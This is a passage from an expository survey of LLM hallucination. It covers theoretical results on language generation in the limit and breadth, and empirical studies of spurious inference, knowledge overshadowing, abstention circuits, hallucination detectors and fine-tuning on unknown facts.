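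Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapted the game from a problem that Mark Gold posed in 1967, in which the learner has to name the adversary's language. Gold showed that this is impossible even for some simple collections of languages. It is possible for few collections, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which ones.

An example with integers shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose the adversary's language contains either all integers or all integers from some minimum upward. The number $n$ could stand for the statement that a village was inhabited in year $n$. The village was either founded in a particular year or has always been inhabited, and it is never abandoned.

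To defeat a learner that has to name the language, the adversary begins by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continued forever, the floor would be 0, so the learner must eventually name that language. As soon as it does, the adversary lists -1 and carries on upward until the learner names a floor of -1. Then it lists -2, and repeats the process forever. The full list contains every integer, so the language has no floor, but the learner wrongly names one infinitely often.

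Angluin's condition explains the failure. A learner can identify the languages in a collection only if each has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate language. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside the smaller language containing every integer from the lowest of them upward.

Producing a new valid number is easier. The learner can output one more than the largest number listed so far. That number is valid wherever the floor is, so the learner doesn't need to know which language the adversary picked.

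### An algorithm for every numbered list

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can generate in the limit from every countable collection of languages, meaning one that fits in a numbered list. A learner that simply generates from the first candidate containing all the strings listed so far can fail, because that candidate may be too large. If "all integers" is first on the list, nothing the adversary lists will rule it out, and the learner may go on producing numbers below the floor forever.

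At step $t$, their algorithm takes the first $t$ candidates and discards any that lack a listed string. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every earlier remaining candidate. The learner generates from the last critical one. In the table, the true floor is -2.

| Step | Adversary lists | Candidate that joins the comparison | Learner generates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | All integers | All integers |
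| 2 | -2 | From 0 upward (ruled out by -2) | All integers |
| 3 | 0 | From -1 upward (ruled out by -2) | All integers |
| 4 | -1 | From -2 upward | From -2 upward |
| 5 | 1 | From -3 upward (fits, but isn't critical) | From -2 upward |

In the first three steps the learner may output -50, which is false. From the fourth step on, it makes no errors.

The same thing happens with any countable collection. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$ on the list, and each one that lacks some string in $K$ drops out when the adversary shows that string. Once all of these have dropped out, $K$ is critical. Critical candidates further down the list lie inside $K$, so the learner can safely generate from them, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes. But the learner doesn't know which candidate is $K$, so it keeps moving down the list, possibly to ever thinner parts of the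 language.

This result counts against the idea that a model that produces new statements must also produce false ones. The simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models depends on the assumption that all unseen claims look equally likely to be true. Here, however, the list of candidates provides enough information to make some unseen strings safe to produce.

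The guarantee has one practical weakness, because the adversary can choose an order that delays $t^*$ for as long as it likes. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give another algorithm that is correct once it has received a certain number of different strings. The number depends on the list and on $K$, but not on the adversary's order. But the algorithm has to know whether groups of candidates have finitely or infinitely many strings in common, which a learner can't always discover by checking strings one at a time.

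### Why full breadth fails

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replace the adversary's list with random samples from $K$, which is closer to how developers train models. After $n$ samples $S_n$, the algorithm produces a generator $G_n$. Its support, $\mathrm{supp}(G_n)$, is the set of strings that it outputs with non-zero probability. The algorithm is consistent if, as $n$ grows, the probability that the support contains only new valid strings approaches 1. It has breadth if the probability that the support contains *all* the new valid strings approaches 1. An algorithm with both properties satisfies

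$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) = K \setminus S_n\big] \to 1.$$

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves this for a collection whose languages a learner can't identify in Gold's sense. The theorem applies to generators for which a program can decide whether they could ever output a given string, and they show that this includes any model that writes one token at a time. The main idea of the proof is to use the generator to identify the language. If its possible outputs were exactly the valid strings, a learner could test candidate languages against them and pick the right one from the list, which is impossible for such a collection.

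Charikar and Pabbaraju independently proved a similar result for the integers with an unknown lower bound, without any condition on the generator. They stop the adversary's list at some point and let the generator continue alone. The generator may still make finitely many errors, and a number counts as covered if the adversary has listed it or the generator has already produced it.

No generator can meet even this easier requirement. The adversary again starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The floor might be 0, so at some point the generator must reach a state in which it would output only finitely many negative numbers if it saw no more examples. The adversary then lists -1 and continues upward until the generator would output only finitely many numbers below -1. It does the same with -2, -3 and so on. In the end the adversary lists every integer, so there is no floor, but the generator keeps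 returning to states in which it would leave out infinitely many negative numbers.

Some collections are easier. In another of their examples, the language contains either all integers or all integers except one. A learner can't identify the language here either, since any finite list leaves infinitely many numbers that might be the missing one. But a generator can output 0, -1, 1, -2, 2 and so on. This covers the whole language with at most one error, although it doesn't meet the stricter definition of Kalavasis and colleagues.

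The conflict also disappears in the limit if the list of candidates is finite, because a learner can then eventually name the language. If any floor had to lie between -1,000 and 0, the number -1,001 would prove that there was none. Until it appeared, the learner could safely assume that the lowest number listed so far was the floor. But no fixed number of examples is enough for the learner to be sure, because the adversary can withhold -1,001 for as long as it likes.

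### Learning from labelled falsehoods

The learner can achieve full breadth in the village example if it also receives false statements labelled as false. It starts by assuming that there is no floor. When a false year arrives, it puts the floor just above the highest false year so far. If the founding year is -2, the statement about year -3 must arrive eventually, and from then on the learner has exactly the right set. If there is no floor, no false year ever arrives, and the learner is right from the start.

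Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples make consistent generation with breadth possible for every countable collection. They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which trains a model on what not to write. The support is limited, because the theorem assumes that every false string eventually appears, labelled as false, while human raters see only a tiny fraction of possible false statements. In the village example, one label is enough to answer the question for all earlier years, but a label on a wrong birthday for Colin Merivale rules out only one date out of 365 and gives no information about anyone else.

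The learner in this example also states falsehoods while it waits for the labels, which it could avoid by checking first. Charikar and Pabbaraju consider a learner that can ask at every step whether a string of its choice is valid. In the village example, it could ask about years -1, -2, -3 and so on, and state only those confirmed as valid. It would then make no errors, and if there were no floor, it would eventually reach every year. The 2018 method by Kalai and others, in which a learner consults a judge, has a similar purpose.

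### A guaranteed share of the language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask for a share of the language instead of all of it. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of all valid strings that the learner ever outputs. The lower density of $O$ is

$$\mu_{\text{low}}(O, K) = \liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_N\}|}{N}.$$

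A lower density of 1/8 means that the learner eventually covers at least about an eighth of the first $N$ strings, for every large $N$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei construct one that makes only finitely many errors and has a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei reaches 1/2.

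No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can always list the first string in the order that neither side has used. This is true even if the learner knows $K$ from the start, so the missing half results from the rules of the game rather than from avoiding falsehoods.

In the village example, a simple rule lets the learner reach a density of at least 1/4 without error. The learner outputs the unused number closest to zero that is above the lowest number listed so far. Each side uses up at most one number per step, so by the time both sides have used all the positive numbers up to some large $M$, the learner has supplied at least about $M/2$ of the roughly $2M$ integers between $-M$ and $M$.

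A learner's output can have positive density and still leave a large gap. If the adversary lists the years 0, -1, -2, -3 and so on downward, this learner produces only positive years. It could close the gap, at the risk of a single error, by outputting the year just before each new lowest year that appears. If the village has a founding year, this output is false only when the new lowest year is the founding year, which happens once. If people have always lived there, the output is never false, and over time the learner can reach the whole negative range. At any given moment, though, it still has no way to determine how far back it can safely go.

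Kleinberg and Wei prove a similar general result for a learner that names, at each step, the language it is generating from. The learner can name exactly $K$ infinitely often and still, from some step on, name only languages inside $K$. For some collections, however, the density of the languages it names must also repeatedly fall towards zero, so the learner moves back and forth between naming all of $K$ and naming a very small part of it.

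These results assume that every string on the adversary's list is valid, which is not true of web text. Panigrahi and colleagues mention research in which the adversary may insert invalid strings or leave out valid ones. If the founding year is -2 and one mistaken document mentions the year -1,000, the learner that fills in every year above the lowest listed one may produce all 997 false years from -999 to -3. The learner that only adds one to the largest year is unaffected. In this example, the broader learner is more vulnerable to errors in its training text.

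### Errors that don't buy breadth

Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner go on making errors forever, but limit how often. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to $t$ at which the learner fails to output a new valid string, its hallucination rate is at most $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta.$$

A learner can make infinitely many errors while its error rate tends to zero. For example, one that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes a thousand errors in its first million steps. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that allowing even errors this rare makes generation possible for some collections that no learner can generate with finitely many errors.

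They also find a strict hierarchy. For every hallucination rate $\beta$ above zero, there is a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but at no lower one. The hierarchy becomes finer when breadth is included. For every such $\beta$ and every density $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection for which a learner can reach density $\alpha$ at rate $\beta$, but it can't reach a lower rate even by accepting less density, or a higher density even by hallucinating more. In one extreme case, a learner can generate with finitely many errors but only at density zero, and allowing unlimited errors would not raise the density.

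The hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to put in a numbered list. For countable collections, a learner can always make only finitely many errors and achieve a density of 1/2. Any collection of languages defined by computer programs is countable, because the programs can be numbered.

The possible sets of arbitrary facts about infinitely many people, however, form an uncountable collection. Suppose each valid string pairs a person with a membership number of any length, and the numbers follow no pattern. The adversary can wait for the learner's guesses about a person and then list that person with a number the learner has not guessed, so a learner that follows a fixed rule never produces a correct new pair. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that collections with this property exist, and no permitted rate of hallucination helps with them. Similarly,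 in the case of Merivale's birthday, more guessing would add false dates without adding knowledge.

### What breadth means for an assistant

Kalavasis and colleagues obtain the same conflict with random samples, so it does not depend on an adversary choosing the worst possible order, which may seem the least realistic part of these models. Their definition of breadth is a larger obstacle to applying the theorem, because it depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how probable they are. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so with pure sampling it could in principle write any string. By this definition it has full breadth and is inconsistent, even if only one in a trillion of its answers contains a falsehood. Methods such as nucleus sampling, which cut off improbable tokens, can make some falsehoods impossible but may also remove valid strings.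 The theorem does not establish how often a model with full breadth would have to hallucinate.

Full breadth is also more than most people want from an assistant. If the true statement of Merivale's birthday is a valid string, a model with full breadth must be able to produce it without having seen it. To also be consistent, the model must be unable to produce any of the 364 false ones. A model that answers "I don't know" lacks full breadth but states nothing false. The game doesn't allow this answer, because the learner has to output a new string from the language at every step.

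Breadth also doesn't measure fluency, since a model that knows only about the village's later years can describe them in perfect sentences. Few users will notice if the missing strings are alternative wordings of answers the model can already give, but a historian will find the model much less useful if those strings cover a thousand years of the village's history. Kleinberg and Wei also connect breadth with the concern that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could make writing more uniform, which would be a real loss even if every sentence were true.

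The theorems therefore allow more truthful generalisation than the term "trade-off" suggests. For every countable collection of languages, a learner can produce infinitely many new strings, only finitely many of them false, while covering a fixed share of the language it is learning. But it can't always cover the whole language without producing false strings.

### Knowledge that the data don't contain

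The learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game starts with a list of languages that is guaranteed to include the right one, but no developer has such a list for true statements about the world. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) ask what a learner can do without such knowledge. They let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of true statements and, like Kalai and Vempala, measure hallucination as the share of a model's output that is false.

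Wu and colleagues consider a "proper" learner, which must choose its model from a fixed set, and assume that all its training statements are true. They prove that this learner can fail even when the set contains only two models and one of them never hallucinates.

In their construction, statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. One model produces points spread evenly over the left half, and the other does the same on the right. In one possible world, every point on the left is true, along with a large but finite number of points scattered on the right. In the other world, the sides are reversed. In both worlds, half of the training data comes from each side. If there are enough scattered points, the sample will probably contain none of them twice, and the two worlds then look identical. In at least one world, the learner has at least about a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong model,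 whose output is almost entirely false. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for any sample size there is a world with enough scattered points.

This proof depends heavily on the learner having only two models to choose from. Each covers an entire half of the line, and neither can be limited to what the data support. Developers also choose from a fixed set, the possible parameter settings of a network, but that set includes models that stay close to the data as well as models that go far beyond it. A learner not restricted to a fixed set could simply reproduce its training statements, though it would then not generalise.

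Prior knowledge about the shape of the truth removes the obstacle for a learner that may output any model. Suppose the learner knows that $\mathcal{T}$ belongs to a class of possible fact sets with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$. This is the largest number of statements to which the class can assign true and false in every combination. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a sample whose size is at most of the order of

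$$\frac{d \log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for a hallucination rate below $\varepsilon$. The resulting model is also at least as informative as the source of the training data, for example in the share of its output that is new. Their learner finds all the fact sets that fit the data and picks the most informative model that would rarely be false under any of them. They note that this method isn't computationally efficient.

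The learner's freedom to leave out true statements is essential here. In another of their examples, the learner knows that the truth is one of two sets of 100 statements, which have one statement in common. The training data contain only that statement. If the learner must spread its output evenly over one of the sets, then for at least one of the two possible truths it has at least an even chance of picking the wrong set and being wrong 99 per cent of the time. Without this requirement, it can repeat the one statement it knows to be true.

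The village example has a VC dimension of only 1, because the class can make any single year true or false but can't make one year true and a later year false. A learner therefore needs few samples, even though full breadth is impossible. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues weigh statements by probability. Years far below the lowest one in a large sample are rare in the source, so a learner that leaves them out misses little of the total probability.

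For birthdays, knowing that everyone has exactly one doesn't help much. With $N$ people, the class of possible fact sets has a VC dimension of $N$, because one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's. The sample the theorem requires therefore grows in proportion to the number of people.

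## Do generalising and inventing share a mechanism? (from 2024)

The theorems on breadth describe what an ideal learner could do, not what happens inside a trained network. A network might use the same computation to infer facts and to invent them, so that weakening one would weaken the other. It might also have a separate signal that controls whether it answers at all, which developers could adjust without changing the inference. Researchers have found evidence for both.

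### The same inference, valid and spurious

In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) five openly released models on short sentences about 100 invented people. Each person belonged to one of five groups of 20 whose members shared two attributes, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training text gave the first attribute for everyone but the second for only four people in each group. The researchers then tested whether the models would assign the second attribute to the other 16.

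Inferring a person's language from the city they live in is sensible, but in the other datasets the two attributes had no causal connection. For example, people born in Brazil coded in Assembly, and in one dataset people living in Paris spoke Mandarin. Huang and colleagues count inferring one attribute from the other in these datasets as hallucination.

Each model ranked ten candidate answers by probability, and the table shows the average rank of the answer that continued the pattern, with 0 as the top rank. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give, and guessed among the five answers of that kind, would average 2.

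| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

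All five models made the sensible inference almost perfectly. They also learned most of the spurious patterns, with 17 of the 20 averages for those better than 2. These patterns were harder to learn, probably because pretraining had already linked Paris with French. The researchers tried six learning rates (the size of each training step) and reported the best result for each case, so the table shows what fine-tuning can achieve more than its usual result.

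The spurious inferences may not be errors of reasoning. Someone who knew of four Brazilians who all coded in Assembly might guess that a fifth did too. The guess becomes a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, and the experiment didn't include "I don't know" among the candidate answers. It therefore supports the idea that generalising and inventing share a kind of inference, but it doesn't show that a model has to assert what it infers.

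### Why the network fills in the blank

To explain the result, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. With its attention fixed, the score it gives to answer $a$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$ is

$$f\big((s,r),a\big) = W(a,s) + W(a,r),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers. In one version of the network, training adjusts $W$ directly. In the other, $W$ is the product of two smaller sets of parameters, $W_O W_V^\top$, as in ordinary transformers. Both versions can represent exactly the same scores, but training leads them to different solutions.

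The version with a single matrix tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The version with a product tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Minimising the nuclear norm favours matrices in which a few patterns account for all the columns.

A small example, simpler than the one in the paper, shows the difference. Suppose the training text states that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. Put Alice and Raul in the columns, and Paris and French in the rows:

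$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The text doesn't determine $x$, the link between Raul and French. The first version minimises the Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{3+x^2}$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so it leaves the blank empty. The second version minimises the nuclear norm, which falls from 2.24 at $x=0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x=1$, where Raul's column matches Alice's, so it fills in "French".

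Huang and colleagues prove a general form of this. Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number of people in each group whose second attribute appears in the training text, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number for whom it is missing. Under some regularity conditions, the version with a product scores the pattern's answer above every other answer by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

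With four people in training and 16 in the test, that is 0.5, compared with at least 1 for statements in the training text. The single-matrix version gives every candidate for the second attribute the same score, so it does no better than chance.

The formula depends only on how many people there are of each kind, so it is the same for a language that people speak because of where they live and a programming language that matches their birthplace by accident. In an experiment with 80 subjects, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with a product inferred the missing attributes. The other could make neither valid nor spurious inferences.

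This is the most direct evidence that generalising and inventing share a mechanism, though it comes from a tiny network and one type of inference. A large model may have learned elsewhere that cities affect people's languages and that sports don't determine their taste in music. The weaker results for wrong languages suggest that this knowledge has some effect.

The mechanism also needs a pattern to extend. If the fine-tuning text described Colin Merivale as a vicar and mentioned four other vicars, all born on 12 May, a model might give him the same birthday. Without such a coincidence, this mechanism would not lead the model to favour any particular date.

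### Common facts that displace rare ones

Two learned patterns can also conflict when a model answers a question. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one condition in a question overrides another. In an example from their later work, a model was asked to name a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un", because the country overrode the profession.

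Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models from scratch on artificial text. The text contained pairs of statements that shared most of their words, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first is much more common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They measured the relative hallucination rate

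$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

and found that it grew with the logarithm of the popularity ratio $P$, the number of common examples for each rare one:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are fitted constants. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to $R$, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. The relation must break down eventually, since probabilities can't exceed 1. But formulas fitted to the artificial text also predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0 per cent.

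The same kind of relation held for relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the words that distinguish it. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a zero chance that the cat was alive. When the prompt described the apparatus at greater length, making "dead" a smaller part of the text, the model's answer was 50 per cent.

Overshadowing also increased with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. A shortage of memory can't easily explain this, because larger models have more of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress and generalise more, and so merge rare facts into common patterns. They support this with a mathematical upper bound on a model's error on the common statements. The bound falls as those statements become longer and more numerous, and hallucination about the rare ones rises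 under the same conditions. But a fall in this bound doesn't prove that the error itself fell, and hallucination could rise as the error falls without the two changes having the same cause.

Their proposed remedy suggests that the rare fact often survives. The software hides part of the question, such as "Groundhog", and observes which answers the model would then favour. If $X$ is the full question and $X'$ the question with that part hidden, it rescores each candidate answer $y$ that is plausible in both cases as

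$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

This method penalises answers that are probable because of the common words. On the researchers' own test, it raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent without retraining, so the overshadowed words had still influenced the model's probabilities.

### Wrong answers from known facts

Hu and colleagues use a two-scientist test to look for similar failures in commercial models. Each of the test's 2,925 descriptions fits both scientists until a final fact rules one out.

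Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, 36 to 80 per cent of the errors came on comparisons where the model had correctly given the deciding fact for each scientist when asked separately. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4 per cent of the time. Most of these models could compare the facts when the prompt contained them, but sometimes failed to recall and use them together.

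GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and 13.5 per cent otherwise. All eight combinations showed this pattern, so the results don't support a simple preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models follow associations between particular people and attributes, such as a prize or a university. Their fame score used Wikipedia page views, article length and links, so it doesn't measure how often those associations appeared in the training text.

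The paper also presents a theorem in which the model gives whichever of two candidate answers has the more frequent association. The theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the candidates' relative weight, which is much of what it would need to explain. The paper describes its evidence as behavioural, because the researchers couldn't examine the models' internal activity or training data.

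### Signals of what a model knows

A shared inference would matter less if the network also represented how well supported its answer was. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. Larger models did fairly well at both. These advance predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated there.

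Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked for uncertainty in repeated answers instead. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. If a model gives ten different birthdays for Merivale in ten equally weighted attempts, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If it gives Einstein's correct birthday every time, the entropy is zero. The method detects arbitrary guesses but misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

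Later work located such signals inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features. Some features responded to familiar films, cities, songs and athletes, and others to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the assistant decline questions it could normally answer, while strengthening those for familiar names made it invent details about names it would normally decline to discuss. The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that post-training uses a signal from pretraining.

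In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it replied that he played chess. So the model could already invent an answer, and a separate pathway had prevented it from doing so.

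The pathway can also misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models decline questions about invented items more readily than questions about obscure real ones.

### Strengthening the abstention signal

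*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines whether ten instruction-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer a question. Half the questions were unanswerable, some because they concerned things nobody knows and others because they came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

They measured the decision at the first token of the reply, as a margin:

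$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x).$$

Here $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any token that begins an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", and $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any other token. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote.

To find the components responsible, the researchers put adjustable gates on selected attention heads and processing blocks, which make up a transformer. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while applying pressure first to open them all and then to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up a median of 5.2 per cent of the network. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

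The researchers then multiplied the output of one group or the other. The table gives averages over the ten models. A false commitment is an answer to an unanswerable question, and a false abstention is a refusal to answer an answerable one.

| Strength | False commitments, abstention components amplified | False abstentions, answering components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.6% | 32.0% |
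| 3 times | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| 10 times | 26.4% | 5.9% |
| 100 times | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 times | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Tripling the abstention components reduced false commitments by a third but raised false abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent, so the share of correct decisions stayed at about 69 per cent. The models abstained more often but did not get better at identifying which questions they could answer.

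At extreme strengths, most of the benefit disappeared. Each layer rescales the combined signal to a standard size, so once an amplified component far outweighs the others, further amplification changes little. At these strengths, the answering components could almost eliminate abstention, but the abstention components could not eliminate unsupported answers.

Nguyen and colleagues scored these interventions only by the first token. The scores don't show whether the remaining answers were correct, or whether a network with some components at 1,000 times their normal strength could still write a readable sentence. The rise in false abstentions does show that coverage fell.

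Another experiment suggests that the two functions are not fully separable. Nguyen and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one (0.5 is chance). Removing the abstention components lowered AUROC by only 0.03 on average, while removing the answering components lowered it by 0.17. The components that push a model to answer therefore also carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

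Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier trained on their activity made the right decision in 81.4 per cent of cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for the models' own margins. It reduced false abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, these figures imply that false commitments fell to about 25 per cent, a much smaller improvement. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached about 69 per cent.

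### Holding back an answer after the inference

The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because Huang and colleagues studied how a network arrives at a candidate answer, while the work on abstention concerns whether it states that answer. A network could infer Raul's programming language the same way it infers his spoken language and still not state the answer. To that extent, the shared mechanism doesn't mean that generalisation must lead to false statements.

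But a model can withhold a wrong answer only if some signal distinguishes it from a correct one, and the familiarity of a name often doesn't. Raul's name may count as familiar because it appears in the training text, even though the text contains nothing about how he codes. The scientists in the test by Hu and colleagues pose a similar problem, because the model can recall the relevant facts and still choose the wrong person.

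Hu and colleagues tested several error detectors on this task with a Llama model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, barely above chance, and the best detector based on the model's internal activity reached 0.657. The model was confident in many of its errors, so comparing repeated answers did little to reveal them. A detector with access to both scientists' full profiles, which the others lacked, reached 0.987.

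Semantic entropy did about as badly in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, with an average of 0.53. One likely reason is that entropy is zero both when a model always declines a question and when it always answers correctly. Nguyen and colleagues used the answerable questions only to check whether a model declined them. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one about Merivale's birthday, which has an answer that the model doesn't have.

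### New topics and long answers

Signals of this kind lose some of their value on unfamiliar material. Nguyen and colleagues applied their trained classifiers, unadjusted, to two new sets of questions. The gain over the models' own margins averaged 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the original sets. The new sets resembled the old ones, since one consisted of questions without definitive answers and the other required combining several documents. A more distant topic would therefore be a harder test. Orgad and colleagues had already reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that error detectors trained on a model's internal activity generalised poorly from one dataset to another.

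Long answers need a decision for every claim, not just for the first token. A model may have good reason to begin a biography of Merivale but no basis for the birthday it gives in the third sentence. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This works on longer text but requires many extra model runs.

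In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) instead trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. So the internal signal persists past the first token, at least for this type of claim.

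Even a good detector makes more mistakes as answers get longer. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 64 per cent of biographies made up of 20 true claims. Deleting only the flagged claims would remove some true ones, but rejecting every biography with a flag would discard most of the accurate biographies.

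## Rewarding abstention and measuring what it costs (from 2024)

A model's internal signal that it lacks the relevant knowledge helps users only if post-training teaches the model to act on it. Some common forms of post-training instead teach a model to answer without that knowledge. Researchers have measured this effect since 2024 and tried to reverse it by changing what training rewards.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

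Developers often fine-tune a base model on questions paired with good answers. Suppose one of these answers gives Colin Merivale's birthday, which was not in the base model's training data. Fine-tuning on it may teach the model the date, or to produce a date for anyone. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

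They first sorted factual questions by whether the model could already answer them. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they used greedy decoding once and sampling 16 times, for 170 attempts in total. If every attempt failed, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

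The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts had done little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

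Here $k$ is the number of known facts the model has learned from the training set, divided by the size of that set, and $u$ is the same ratio for unknown facts. If half of the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower the score by about 4.2 points. The measured drop, from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent, was the same size.

Accuracy also fell on questions about facts that the base model had known reliably. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on these questions was 95.6 per cent if training stopped early and 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

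Gekhman and colleagues then took the half of a training set that the model did not know and replaced the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0 to 36.3 per cent and wrong answers fell from 57.0 to 22.4 per cent. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, though it answered slightly fewer questions.

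*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared three possible explanations. Unknown facts might teach a model a general habit of answering without knowledge, use up limited space, or interfere with similar facts that the model already holds. The researchers taught models facts about invented places. When the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, the models forgot more real facts as the number of new ones grew, but when the names were random codes, they forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

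A shortage of space should have caused forgetting in both cases, so the result is good evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name is an obvious code. Interference would also help explain why Wang and colleagues' overloaded models recalled fewer facts than they had room for.

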